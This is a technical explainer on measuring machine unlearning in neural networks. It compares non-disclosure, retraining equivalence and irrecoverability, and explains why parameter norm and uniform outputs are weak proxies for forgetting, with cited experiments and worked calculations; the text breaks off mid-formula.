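# How to Measure Whether a Neural Network Has Forgotten Information, and Where Parameter Norm and Uniform Outputs Mislead

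## What it means for a network to have forgotten something

Machine unlearning means removing chosen data or knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Companies want it when a customer asks them to delete a record, publishers when a model has learned the contents of a copyrighted book, and safety researchers when a model contains dangerous knowledge about making pathogens. Many methods can change a model's behaviour, but it is harder to tell whether the information is gone, partly because "forgotten" has several meanings and a network can satisfy one without satisfying the others.

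In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They then used a range of unlearning methods to make it forget 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. Afterwards the classifier got only about half of those pictures right, the same as a network that had never seen them. But when the researchers trained the unlearned networks a little further, using only the remaining photographs, accuracy on the airplanes rose back to nearly 100% for many of the methods. A network that had never seen the airplanes stayed at about 50% after the same training. The networks that recovered therefore still held information about the airplanes after unlearning, even though their accuracy had not shown it.

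### The parts of a classifier

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, and its weights are the numbers (often millions of them) that training adjusts. An input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by some of the weights and applies a simple nonlinear function. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and the numbers they produce for a given input are that input's activations. The last layer produces one score for each possible answer. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax turns logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

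p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

With three classes and logits of 2, 0 and 0, the probabilities come out at about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11.

Training a classifier requires a measure of error, usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. In the example, the loss is 0.24 if the top-scoring class is correct and 2.24 if one of the others is. Training shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Fine-tuning continues this process on an already trained network, usually for a short time.

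The class that a network reports depends only on which logit is largest. An edit to the last layer can therefore change every answer about airplanes and leave all the hidden layers as they were. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, give the extreme case. Delete the output unit for a class, and accuracy on that class falls to zero, while each hidden layer computes exactly what it computed before. (They also prove that no test of outputs alone can rule this kind of thing out.)

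### Three models to compare

The forget set is the training data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. The original model is trained on both sets, the unlearned model is the result of applying an unlearning method to the original, and the retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Because the starting weights and the order of the examples vary randomly between training runs, "the retrained model" refers to a population of slightly different networks.

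The retrained model is the usual reference for success, and it can still classify many of the forgotten examples correctly. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) tests this on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of images in 200 classes, using a random 1% of the training images as the forget set. The original model classified 99.96% of the forget set correctly. The retrained model classified 58.52% of it correctly, close to its 59.54% accuracy on test images, which it had also never seen. An unlearning method that reduced accuracy on the forget set to zero would miss the target by more than 58 percentage points.

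Networks can also lose information unintentionally. Training a network on a new task can make its performance on an old one collapse, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) suggest that this unintended loss and targeted unlearning lie on a spectrum. The main difference is that in the unintended case nobody has specified a forget set, so there is no statement of what the network should lose and what it should keep. Engineers can also use this kind of loss deliberately. One method that Siddiqui and colleagues tried just fine-tunes the network on the retain set with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and relies on the network gradually losing the rest.

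### Three claims

Someone who reports that a model has forgotten something may be making any of three claims:

- *Non-disclosure*: the model no longer shows the information when people ask for it.
- *Retraining equivalence*: the model is what training without the data would have given, up to the randomness of training.
- *Irrecoverability*: nobody who holds the weights can get the information back out of them.

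Anyone can put a fact back into a network by training on it, so irrecoverability has to be judged against a baseline. In their setting, Siddiqui and colleagues require that further training restore no more accuracy on the forget set than the same training would give a retrained model. Irrecoverability is still a claim about every possible method of recovery, so an experiment can refute it but never fully establish it.

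The airplane pictures are a case of non-disclosure without either of the other two. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, describe a subtler case. Suppose a developer trains a language model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning that another company's model wrote, and later has to remove that reasoning. The developer could teach the model to refuse every question from the dataset, and the model would then pass a test built from those questions. But if the stolen reasoning had made the model better at mathematics in general, it would keep that improvement, which a model retrained without the data would lack.

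A model can also satisfy retraining equivalence but fail non-disclosure. Bogen and colleagues note that a model retrained without a particular phone number may still produce it, based on what it learned from other phone numbers. Likewise, an image generator that never saw a copyrighted picture of Spiderman may still produce a very similar image. In their most worrying case, a company removes a person's records and properly retrains its model. A user who enters that person's address and demographics may still get a correct guess about their health, because the retain set covers many similar people. Yoon and colleagues add that if the retain set contains a copy or paraphrase of the deleted text, a correctly unlearned model *should* be able to answer from it.

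Irrecoverability does not imply retraining equivalence. Overwriting all the weights with random numbers leaves nothing to recover, but the result is clearly not equivalent to a retrained model. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a more realistic example in *Suppression or Deletion*. They took an image model pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a very large general collection, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, and applied twelve methods for forgetting the class "bird". To test whether the class could be recovered, they pushed the unlearned network's bird-specific features at a chosen hidden layer strongly towards their values in the original model, and checked whether the remaining layers produced the label "bird" again. Accuracy on birds returned to 100% for two methods that had reduced it to 0%, but stayed at 0% for a method that resets layers, whichever hidden layer they tried.

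The comparison model gave an awkward result. Jang and colleagues had fine-tuned it afresh from the ImageNet-21K checkpoint without any CIFAR-10 birds, yet it too went from 0% to between 95.7% and 99.6%, depending on the layer. Retraining from a checkpoint removes only what the network learned after that checkpoint, and they attribute the result to features from the earlier training that were already good enough for recognising birds.

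This test borrows activations from the original model, which limits what either result can show. A recovery shows that the later layers can still use bird features supplied to them. A result of zero may show only that the reset layers cannot use those features, and is weaker evidence about what the earlier layers still hold.

### Which purpose needs which claim

For privacy, the natural claim is retraining equivalence. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Machine-learning researchers often interpret this right as covering models trained on the data, though Bogen and colleagues note that this interpretation is still disputed. Someone who invokes the right wants their record treated as if it had never been used, which is what retraining without it achieves. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez,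 Fu and colleagues, 2025) calls privacy the most viable use of unlearning because the specific data points to be removed can be listed.

Dangerous knowledge does not come with a list of training documents to forget. Barez and colleagues warn that a model that has lost a particular recipe for a toxic chemical may work it out again from the harmless chemistry it kept. Equivalence to a model retrained without some listed documents is then not the relevant test. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different reference for such cases, a model that never trained on any example of the unwanted behaviour, including those that nobody put in the forget set. The paper would reserve "unlearning" for this goal and call the removal of listed examples "untraining". The distinction is useful, but the reference is hard to build when nobody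 can find all the examples, and sometimes it is hard even to define. For example, Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that should forget that Paris is the capital of France may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France.

The kind of forgetting a developer needs depends on who has the weights. If outsiders can only query the model, non-disclosure may be enough, provided it holds up under determined questioning. Once the weights are public, anyone can fine-tune them, so the developer needs irrecoverability.

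A third purpose of forgetting is to free capacity for learning something new. The result doesn't need to match a retrained model, but the information does have to leave the weights. If a network stops predicting a class but keeps its hidden features for that class intact, it has freed almost no capacity.

### Why "zero information" is the wrong target

A network can forget a record and still contain information about it. Even a retrained model contains some, as the 58.52% on Tiny-ImageNet shows, because it has learned what the classes look like from other pictures, and that knowledge also applies to the forgotten ones.

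The quantity that should fall to zero is the extra knowledge that came from training on the record itself. Triantafillou and colleagues use a definition of memorization that isolates it. For a training example x with label y, the memorization score is

Pr[f(x) = y], when f trained on all the data, minus Pr[f(x) = y], when f trained on all the data except x.

The probabilities are over the randomness of training. If a picture of a cat is mislabelled "chair", a network can learn that label when the picture is in its training set but would hardly ever produce it otherwise, so the score is close to 1. For an ordinary, correctly labelled picture of a cat, the score is close to 0, and removing the picture's influence may require no change to the model. Xu and Strohmer (2025) build their method on the same idea in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*. They penalise a record's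 marginal contribution, meaning what it adds beyond the retained data, whereas older information-theoretic methods penalised everything the model reveals about the record.

Forgetting too much wastes useful knowledge and can also reveal that something was removed. If a classifier gets 59% of unfamiliar pictures right but 0% of one particular batch, anyone who notices can guess that somebody asked for that batch to be removed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this over-unlearning and count it as a failure, as they do forgetting too little.

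### Membership inference

Privacy researchers usually look for the extra knowledge with membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. Networks tend to be more confident about examples they trained on, so the simplest attack computes the loss on a record and guesses "member" if the loss is low. The usual score is the AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, and random guessing scores 0.5. In the Tiny-ImageNet experiment, one such attack scored 0.82 on the forget set against the original model and 0.49 against the retrained one.

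A failed attack is evidence mainly about the records listed for deletion. Triantafillou and colleagues consider it the wrong test for dangerous knowledge, since a model can hide every trace of those records and still retain knowledge of the subject. The result also depends on what the attacker holds, and an attacker with both the old and new models can detect even a perfect deletion. Bhattacharjee and colleagues deleted records from small models by a method that gives exactly what retraining would give. The attack did no better than chance when it used only the new model, but with both models it scored 0.953 for batches of 250 deleted records and 0.9998 for a single record.

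### Exact, certified and heuristic deletion

Unlearning methods differ in what they promise about the retrained model. *Exact* deletion returns the model that retraining would return or, where training is random, one from the same probability distribution. Retraining itself qualifies, and for some simple models there is a shortcut. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use fixed features φ(x), which turn each input into a list of numbers, and fit only a final layer of weights W on top, with a formula:

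W = (G + λI)⁻¹B, where G = Σ φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ and B = Σ φ(x)yᵀ

Here y encodes the correct label, I is the identity matrix and λ is a constant that keeps the weights from growing too large. The data enter only through the two sums, so deleting a record means subtracting its terms and solving again. A longer pipeline built around this step was tested on 2,400 deletion requests, and the result matched full retraining every time, up to rounding error. With hand-designed features, the model reaches only 49% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Features from a large pretrained network raise this to 98%, but then the guarantee does not cover the data that trained that network.

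*Certified* deletion promises that the unlearned and retrained models are statistically close. In the version that Triantafillou and colleagues set out, two small numbers ε and δ limit the difference. For any set R of possible weights,

Pr[retrained model in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[unlearned model in R] + δ,

and the same holds with the two models swapped. If both numbers are zero, the distributions are identical and the deletion is exact. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome can be more than about 11% likelier under one procedure than under the other. Such methods typically add random noise to blur what remains, and in one comparison by Bhattacharjee and colleagues this lowered accuracy from 96.2% to 94.8%.

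*Heuristic* deletion promises nothing, and most methods for deep networks belong here. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) gives the common recipe, which is to look for weights θ that minimise

L_forget(θ) + λ · L_retain(θ).

The first term rewards bad performance on the forget set, the second rewards good performance on the retain set, and λ (a different constant from the one above) sets the balance. The formula doesn't include the retrained model, so nothing in it makes the method stop at 58.52%, and the method may overshoot or hardly move. In the Tiny-ImageNet experiment, NegGrad, a well-known heuristic method, barely changed accuracy on the forget set, leaving it at 99.72%.

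After a heuristic deletion, researchers still have to measure whether the network has forgotten the data. The obvious way is to compare it with models retrained without that data, but this requires the computation that unlearning was meant to save. When the target is individual records, *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) notes, each new forget set needs its own population of retrained models. For large language models, Yoon and colleagues would accept a substitute, such as a smaller retraining study or the last version saved before the data was introduced, provided that researchers state what it substitutes for. Many evaluations use no reference model and rely on a proxy, an easily measured quantity used in place of the one that matters. Two of the easiest to compute are the overall size of the weights and the evenness of the output probabilities. The arguments for both draw on the maximum-entropy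 principle, the rule of adopting the most uncertain distribution that agrees with what is known.

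## Why small weights and uniform outputs are read as forgetting

To apply the maximum-entropy principle, turn each known fact into a constraint on the probabilities, then find the most uncertain distribution that satisfies them all. Uncertainty here means entropy, which for probabilities p₁, …, p_C over C possible answers is

H(p) = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_C ln p_C).

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Entropy is zero when one answer has probability 1. A prediction of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11 has an entropy of 0.67 nats, and a prediction of three equal probabilities has an entropy of 1.10 nats.

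The rule picks the most uncertain distribution because any other choice would add a claim that nothing known supports. If we know only that a die has six faces, each face gets a probability of 1/6. If we also know that a long record of throws averages 4.5, where a fair die would average 3.5, the probabilities should rise steadily from about 5% for a one to about 35% for a six. Applied to forgetting, the idea is that a network that has lost its information should assign the same probabilities as someone who never had that information.

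### The case for uniform outputs

Suppose a classifier has kept nothing at all that bears on a deleted photograph. Then the only constraint on its prediction is that the probabilities add up to 1. To find the most uncertain prediction, it helps to have a measure of how far one distribution p is from another, q. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p ‖ q) = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + … + p_C ln(p_C/q_C),

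which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Let q be the uniform distribution u, which gives every answer 1/C. The formula then simplifies to

KL(p ‖ u) = ln C − H(p).

Since the left side is never negative, no prediction can have an entropy above ln C, and only the uniform prediction reaches it. The identity also means that moving a prediction towards uniform is the same as raising its entropy. For the three-class prediction above, the distance from uniform is 1.10 − 0.67 = 0.43 nats.

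Jiang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying the Right to be Forgotten*, take this to be what forgetting means. They work on vertical federated learning, where several organisations hold different facts about the same people and train one model together. True forgetting, they argue, requires maximum uncertainty, so their method pushes up H(p) − KL(p ‖ u) on the forget set. (By the identity, this equals 2H(p) − ln C, so the KL term only doubles the strength of the push.)

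The argument for uniform outputs is most convincing against gradient ascent, an older method that raises the cross-entropy loss on the forget set. That loss has no upper limit. It is 6.9 when the correct answer has probability one in a thousand and 13.8 at one in a million, so training can keep raising it and can damage the rest of the network in the process. Gradient ascent also tends to produce a network that is confidently wrong, and a classifier that calls every deleted airplane a frog still treats those pictures differently from others. Khosrowshahli, Asobiela and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reference-Aligned Machine Unlearning*, point out that the distance from uniform can't exceed ln C for C classes, which is 2.30 nats for ten, so training toward uniform outputs has a definite place to stop.

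### The case for small weights

Weights can take any value, so their entropy h is an integral instead of a sum, and it has no maximum until something limits their size. The standard constraint is that a weight averages zero and its square averages S². For any distribution q that satisfies this,

KL(q ‖ N(0, S²)) = ½ ln(2πeS²) − h(q),

where N(0, S²) is the Gaussian, or bell curve, centred at zero with standard deviation S. This is the same argument as for outputs, with the Gaussian in place of the uniform distribution. When S = 1, the Gaussian has an entropy of 1.42 nats, and a flat distribution with the same average square has 1.24.

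Someone who knows only the typical size of the weights, and has seen no data, should therefore adopt the Gaussian as a prior, meaning a distribution held before the data arrive. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior by the probability that the weights give to the data. Taking minus the logarithm turns this product into a sum:

loss on the data + |w|²/(2S²) + a constant.

Here |w| is the parameter norm. Minimising the sum means training with a penalty on the squared norm. At each step, the penalty shrinks every weight in proportion to its size, which is weight decay. If all the data are removed, the loss disappears and the minimum moves to w = 0. On this view, the data hold the weights away from zero, and if a network loses information, its weights should drift back toward zero.

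Gao, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Learning Under Forgetting*, calculate how this drift works for a single learned pattern. Let f be the fraction of training steps in which the pattern appears, η the learning rate and r the fraction of every weight that decay removes at each step. In their simplest model the pattern settles, on average, at this share of its full strength:

(1 − r)ηf / (r + (1 − r)ηf).

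With η = 0.1 and r = 0.001, a pattern that appears in 10% of steps keeps 91% of its strength, and one that appears in 0.1% of steps keeps 9%. If training continues without the pattern, f is zero and the pattern's strength halves about every 690 steps.

In a real network, patterns share weights. Gao and colleagues show that in a linear model the same formula applies to shared directions, and a direction that the remaining data still use stays strong. Decay might therefore erase what was peculiar to a deleted picture of an airplane and leave what it shared with other pictures, which is roughly what a good deletion should do. They also trained a small nonlinear network to link 512 identifiers to eight labels. With decay of 1.2% per step, the network retained only 1.3% of a group of rare associations. When the researchers sampled those associations about 3.4 times as often, it retained 81.9%.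 They judged retention by the probability of the correct label, so the experiment is evidence that decay causes forgetting, but it doesn't show whether the norm can measure forgetting.

Both arguments apply to a network whose weights and biases are all zero, since its logits are all equal and softmax makes its output uniform. But outputs can become nearly uniform well before the weights reach zero. In a three-layer ReLU network without biases, halving all the weights divides the logits by eight, so logits of 2, 0 and 0 become 0.25, 0 and 0. The probabilities go from 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11 to 0.39, 0.30 and 0.30, which is over 99% of the maximum entropy. The network still gives the same answer for every input, because the order of the logits hasn't changed.

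### Counting the cost of the weights

A prior also defines a code, which gives a more literal sense in which small weights hold less information. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) imagines a sender who has the training inputs and the correct outputs, and a receiver who has only the inputs. The sender trains a network, then transmits its weights and corrections for its mistakes. The best network is the one that makes the whole message shortest.

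In an efficient code, something with probability P takes −ln P nats to send. Suppose the sender rounds every weight to the same small tolerance t, and both sides have agreed on a zero-centred Gaussian of fixed width S. A weight w then costs

w²/(2S²) + ln(S√(2π)/t) nats.

Only the w² term depends on the weight, so the message gets longer as the squared norm grows, and weight decay shortens it. Gao and colleagues rely on this relationship when they use the norm as a proxy for stored information. They present it as an approximation that requires a fixed Gaussian code and small training steps.

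Hinton and van Camp themselves call the scheme crude. It sends every weight with equal precision, although a network often works just as well when many of its weights are only roughly right, and they describe this as "a terrible waste of bits". Their alternative replaces each weight with a Gaussian cloud of possible values, with centre m and spread s. The sender uses random bits to pick a value from the cloud and transmits it precisely. Once the receiver has the whole message, the receiver can rerun the sender's learning algorithm, reconstruct the cloud and work out which random bits the sender used. The message has delivered those bits as well, so they come off its cost. (Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace this idea to Wallace in 1990.)

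For example, take a weight with m = 2 and s = 0.1, a prior with S = 1, and a tolerance of 0.001. Sending the value costs 9.83 nats on average and the refund is 6.02, so the net cost is 3.81. The tolerance cancels out. For d weights, the net cost is the KL divergence from the prior to the cloud:

KL(N(m, s²I) ‖ N(0, S²I)) = |m|²/(2S²) + (d/2)(s²/S² − 1 − ln(s²/S²)).

The part with |m|² is the norm term and the rest is the precision term. For a single weight, the totals are:

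| Centre m | Spread s | Nats if S = 1 | Nats if S = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 3.81 | 4.13 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.31 | 4.11 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.81 | 4.11 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.32 | 2.52 |

With S = 1, halving the weight's centre from 2 to 1 removes 1.50 nats of information. Keeping the centre at 2 and widening the spread from 0.1 to 0.5 removes 1.49 nats. In practice, widening the spread means adding random noise to the weight, which raises its average square from 4.01 to 4.25. The two methods therefore remove almost the same amount of information, but the first lowers the norm and the second raises it.

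Moving the centre all the way to zero still leaves 1.81 nats, because knowing that a weight lies within about 0.1 of zero is much more specific than the prior. The norm is an even poorer guide to information in the last column of the table, where the prior is ten times as wide. There, halving the weight saves less than 0.02 nats, while the noise saves 1.61. The two columns describe the same network and differ only in the analyst's choice of S.

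A trained network has one value for each weight and no cloud, so the spread has to come from somewhere. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, derive it from how much disturbance the network can tolerate. They look for the cloud that minimises

expected loss + β · KL(cloud ‖ prior),

where β sets the price of a nat. If changing a weight barely affects the loss, its cloud can be wide and cheap. If small changes ruin the predictions, it has to be narrow and expensive. In the Gaussian case, the best spread shrinks as the loss curves more sharply around the trained weights, and equals S wherever the loss is flat. They tracked this sensitivity while a small network learned to separate two classes of points, and it grew as the boundary that the network had learned became more complex.

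Achille and colleagues stress that the prior and the cloud are both arbitrary choices, like the choice of a unit. A number of nats therefore has no meaning unless you state both. The measure is still useful. *Minimal Random Code Learning with Mean-KL Parameterization* (2023) uses the same divergence to compress networks, by setting a limit in nats and training the best network that fits within it.

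### From short codes to short programs

A Gaussian code treats weights as unrelated numbers, so it can make a network look complicated when a short rule would generate all its weights. Kolmogorov complexity avoids this problem. The complexity K(f) of a function f is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. No general procedure can calculate K(f), but Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that for some networks it fixes the smallest possible norm. If the weights must be multiples of a small step δ, then

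smallest possible |w|²/δ² ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. The minimum is over all networks, of every size, that compute f.

The proof works in both directions. Every non-zero weight is at least δ in size, so a network with a small norm has few of them. Their positions take about log₂ k bits each, where k is the number of non-zero weights, and little else needs describing, so a small norm implies a short program. Conversely, Musat stores a program in the pattern of non-zero entries in a large, mostly zero matrix and adds a small circuit that reads the pattern and runs it. By this formula, a million-bit program needs about 50,000 non-zero weights.

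This is the best support for using the norm as a measure of information, because a low enough norm limits what such a network can contain. But the conditions are demanding. The network must be looped, meaning it applies the same layers repeatedly, and have a memory that can grow, so that it can run any program. Its weights must also have fixed precision. The equality holds only for the network with the smallest norm, which ordinary training may never find. For any other network, the norm gives only an upper limit on the length of the program.

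Musat also finds that the result does not readily carry over to Gaussian priors. As networks with independent random weights get larger, either small norms become vanishingly rare or almost none of the networks ever produce any output. Large modern networks also usually train with decoupled weight decay, which shrinks the weights in a separate step from the loss gradient, so the classical derivation of weight decay from a Gaussian prior does not apply.

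Even where the cap applies, it limits only the total information stored in the network. A ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits, or two or three non-zero weights out of those 50,000, so the norm could fall a long way while the network still stored the phone number.

*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) also connects network weights to program length, using a prior under which the norm of the weights carries no information about the program stored in them. Each bit of the program is stored in a table as a weight of +1 or −1, and the prior gives the two values equal probability. A weight that holds part of the program takes one bit to encode, while an unused weight, whose sign is random, takes none. Randomising all the signs would erase the program completely without changing the norm of the table.

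Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Information Transfer in Neural Networks*, encode the labels of fresh examples, which avoids having to choose a code for the weights. They encode the labels in batches, training the network on each batch before it predicts the next. A network that already has information about the task predicts better and learns faster, so its code is shorter, and the saving over a reference network measures that information. They applied this to networks that had learned four image tasks in succession. When each task kept its own output layer, accuracy on the first task was 47.9% and the saving was 11,500 nats. When the tasks shared one output layer, accuracy on the first task was 0.0%, but the saving was still 10,400 nats. By this measure, about 90% of the information remained despite the total loss of accuracy. However, the method misses memorised records.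 For a network that had learned random labels, the saving stayed close to zero because nothing it had memorised helped with new examples.

### What the network still knows

The argument for uniform outputs assumes that the network has kept nothing relevant to the deleted picture, but deletion is rarely meant to remove that much. The maximum-entropy principle always applies subject to the information that remains, and a network that has forgotten one photograph of an airplane should still be able to recognize airplanes.

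Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier has forgotten a particular airplane picture but still assigns it a 90% probability of showing one of the four kinds of vehicle rather than one of the six kinds of animal. The most uncertain prediction consistent with that gives each vehicle 22.5% and each animal about 1.7%. Its entropy is 1.75 nats, compared with 2.30 for a uniform prediction. Forcing the output to be uniform would remove the distinction between vehicles and animals, which the network learned from thousands of pictures that were not meant to be forgotten. Retrained models often predict the exact class correctly, as they did on Tiny-ImageNet.

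Uniform output is the right target when the remaining knowledge has no bearing on the answer. If an organisation assigned account numbers at random, a model that has forgotten a customer's number should give each possible last digit a probability of 10%. Uniform output could also be right when the purpose is non-disclosure and the developer is willing to lose related knowledge. It is the wrong target for deleting ordinary training examples, because what the model learned from the remaining data usually does bear on the answer.

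Khosrowshahli and colleagues tried two targets, the uniform one and the network's average prediction on held-out images. They scored each method by its average gap from a retrained model across four measures, including test accuracy and a membership inference attack. With 10% of CIFAR-10 to forget, the best held-out version had a gap of 2.23 percentage points and the best uniform version 2.53. With 50% to forget, the best uniform version had the smaller gap, at 6.75 points compared with 9.22 for the best held-out version.

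These results are weak evidence about which target is right. If the held-out images come equally from all ten classes, an accurate classifier's average prediction is close to 10% per class, so the two targets may have been nearly the same. In the 50% experiment, the uniform version came closer to the retrained model largely because it lost more accuracy. It scored 84.8% on test images, compared with 92.1% for the held-out version and 79.7% for the retrained model. Aiming at uniform outputs also didn't guarantee much forgetting. In the 10% experiment, the best uniform version still classified 98.6% of the forget set correctly, more than the retrained model's 94.3%.

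High-entropy outputs can also fully identify the correct class. A ten-class network that gives the correct class zero probability and every other class 1/9 has an entropy of 2.20 nats, about 95% of the maximum. Anyone who notices the pattern can find the correct class every time by picking the one with zero probability.

### What the norm argument assumes

The maximum-entropy argument is weaker for weights than for outputs because it takes the size of the weights as given. It shows that the Gaussian is the most uncertain distribution of a given size, not that the size should fall, and shrinking a Gaussian lowers its entropy. A million weights drawn from a prior with S = 0.05 will have a norm close to 50, yet they contain no information about any data. Zero is the most probable single point under the prior, but ignorance corresponds to the whole distribution, and a large network's weights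 drawn from that distribution almost never have a norm near zero.

Concluding from this that "smaller means less information" requires a prior with a single peak at zero. Hinton and van Camp discuss networks in which a few weights are near 1 and the rest are near 0, where a prior with a peak at each value gives a much shorter code. Suppose both peaks are equally likely and have a standard deviation of 0.1. At fixed precision, shrinking a weight from 1 to 0.5 then adds about 11.8 nats to the code length, because it moves the weight from a common value to a very rare one.

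Zero is an odd centre for the prior in unlearning, because the distance from it reflects everything the network has learned, from the retain set as well as the forget set. The retrained model's weights are a more natural centre. With that choice, the norm term becomes the squared distance between the unlearned and retrained weights, divided by 2S². An unlearned model could have exactly the same norm as a retrained one and still be far from it. To protect the rest of the model's knowledge, Jiang and colleagues penalise distance from the *original* weights while pushing the outputs towards uniform, so a method can optimise one of the two proxies while keeping the other roughly constant.

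The argument also holds only if precision stays fixed, since otherwise a change in the precision term can cancel or outweigh a change in the norm. Unlearning methods that add noise change the precision by design. A method may also change it by moving the network to a region where the loss is more sensitive to the weights, because the weights could then become smaller while each one needed more digits.

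Finally, small weights can indicate forgetting only if the scale of the weights affects what the network computes. In many common architectures, an engineer can often make some weights smaller without changing any output.

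## Reading the parameter norm

To compute the parameter norm, square every weight, add up the squares and take the square root. The same calculation on a single weight matrix gives that matrix's Frobenius norm, and the squares add up across layers:

|w|² = |W₁|² + |W₂|² + … + |W_L|².

The number means nothing alone, so most of the work lies in choosing what to compare it with.

### Taking the measurement

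The norm of each layer should be recorded as well as the total, because the total may barely change when one layer changes a lot. Suppose a network has 100 layers with a norm of 10 each, for a total norm of 100. If an unlearning method shrinks one layer's norm by 10%, the total only falls to 99.9.

Real changes can be this local. In knowledge editing, researchers rewrite individual facts in a language model by changing a few of its matrices. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) reports that over thousands of edits to the open model Llama3-8B, the norms of the edited matrices grew more than tenfold with one method and doubled with another. The norms of the matrices before and after them in the network didn't change.

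Measuring the parameter norm before and after unlearning is not enough, because ordinary training also changes the norm. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (Gupta, Fang and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of the language model Llama-2 before and after further training on programming. One version had continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens of Python, and others were fine-tuned on 110,000 programming questions and answers. The norms of the updated matrices rose in every case.

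To see why a rise is so common, write the update to a matrix W as ΔW and expand the square:

|W + ΔW|² = |W|² + 2⟨W, ΔW⟩ + |ΔW|².

Here ⟨W, ΔW⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The last term is always positive, so the norm falls only if the update points against the existing weights strongly enough for the negative middle term to outweigh it. In a matrix with millions of entries, an update unrelated to the existing weights is nearly at right angles to them, so the middle term is small and the norm tends to rise.

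The remedy is a control run, which trains the original model for the same number of steps, with the same learning rate and weight decay, but without the forgetting step. (If the method works by leaving the forget set out of further training, the control has to include that set.) For example, suppose the original model has a norm of 200, the unlearned model 201 and the control 204. The unlearned model's norm is 0.5% higher than the original's but 1.5% lower than the control's. The control is worth repeating with several random seeds, since a difference smaller than the usual spread between runs is not evidence of anything.

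### When weight decay does the forgetting

The norm has its best chance of tracking forgetting when weight decay is what removes the information. In AdamW, a common optimiser for language models, decay multiplies every weight by 1 − γλ at each step, where γ is the learning rate and λ the decay setting. After t steps, a component of the weights that no data support has shrunk to

(1 − γλ)^t

of its original size. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, the component loses 0.003% per step. Its half-life is about 23,100 steps, and it takes about 153,500 steps to fall to 1%. An unlearning run of 1,000 steps would remove only 3% of it, so at these settings decay alone can't explain a quick success.

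In real training runs, the learning rate γ changes over time. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, therefore multiply the factors 1 − γλ for all the steps between two points in training and call the product the cumulative weight decay. The final weights are the sum of the starting weights and every later update, each multiplied by the cumulative decay from its own step to the end. Once an update's cumulative decay is close to zero, the update contributes almost nothing directly to the final weights.

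They tested whether a model also forgets the examples that produced old updates. During one stretch of training, they inserted benchmark questions into the data of a 124-million-parameter language model, repeating some of them 144 times. Then they continued training on fresh text. At first the model was much more accurate on the inserted questions than on comparable ones it had never seen. After about 12.5 billion more tokens, this difference had disappeared, even for the questions repeated 144 times.

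Bordt and colleagues also continued training the same contaminated model with four different decay settings. Stronger decay made it forget faster, and in all four runs the advantage on the inserted questions faded faster than the cumulative decay. They therefore use cumulative decay as a cautious estimate of forgetting in models too expensive to experiment on. By this estimate, OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training, and Llama 3 405B the data from the first 10% (assuming a decay setting of 0.1).

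Only the decay setting differed between the four runs, so this is good evidence that decay speeds up forgetting. But the model also forgot without any decay, and when the researchers trained it repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens instead of fresh text, the advantage levelled off above zero. New data therefore seem to cause much of the forgetting. The experiments covered only benchmark questions, and Bordt and colleagues warn that a model may forget random strings or personal details at a different rate. The decay of an update also does not remove all its effects, because early data influence how later training proceeds.

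A network can lose nearly everything specific to its early data while its parameter norm stays level or rises, because training adds new updates as weight decay removes old ones. The norm falls only if decay removes more than the new updates add. Bordt and colleagues calculate cumulative decay from the learning rates and the weight decay setting, without measuring any weights.

In *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2020) tested the link between small weights and lost information more directly. They divided an image classifier into core weights, which would never have to forget anything, and user weights, which affected the output only linearly. They trained the user weights with a penalty of (μ/2)|w|² and then deleted 10% of the training images in ten batches. They estimated how much information about the deleted images remained in the weights,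 which limits what any attacker could extract. The estimate was lower when μ was larger, but too large a penalty reduced accuracy.

The explanation lies in the shape of the loss. A strong penalty makes it curve upwards steeply in every direction, so there is a single best set of weights, and deleting a few examples can't move it far. If b of the n examples are deleted, the best weights move by at most

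2bG/(nμ),

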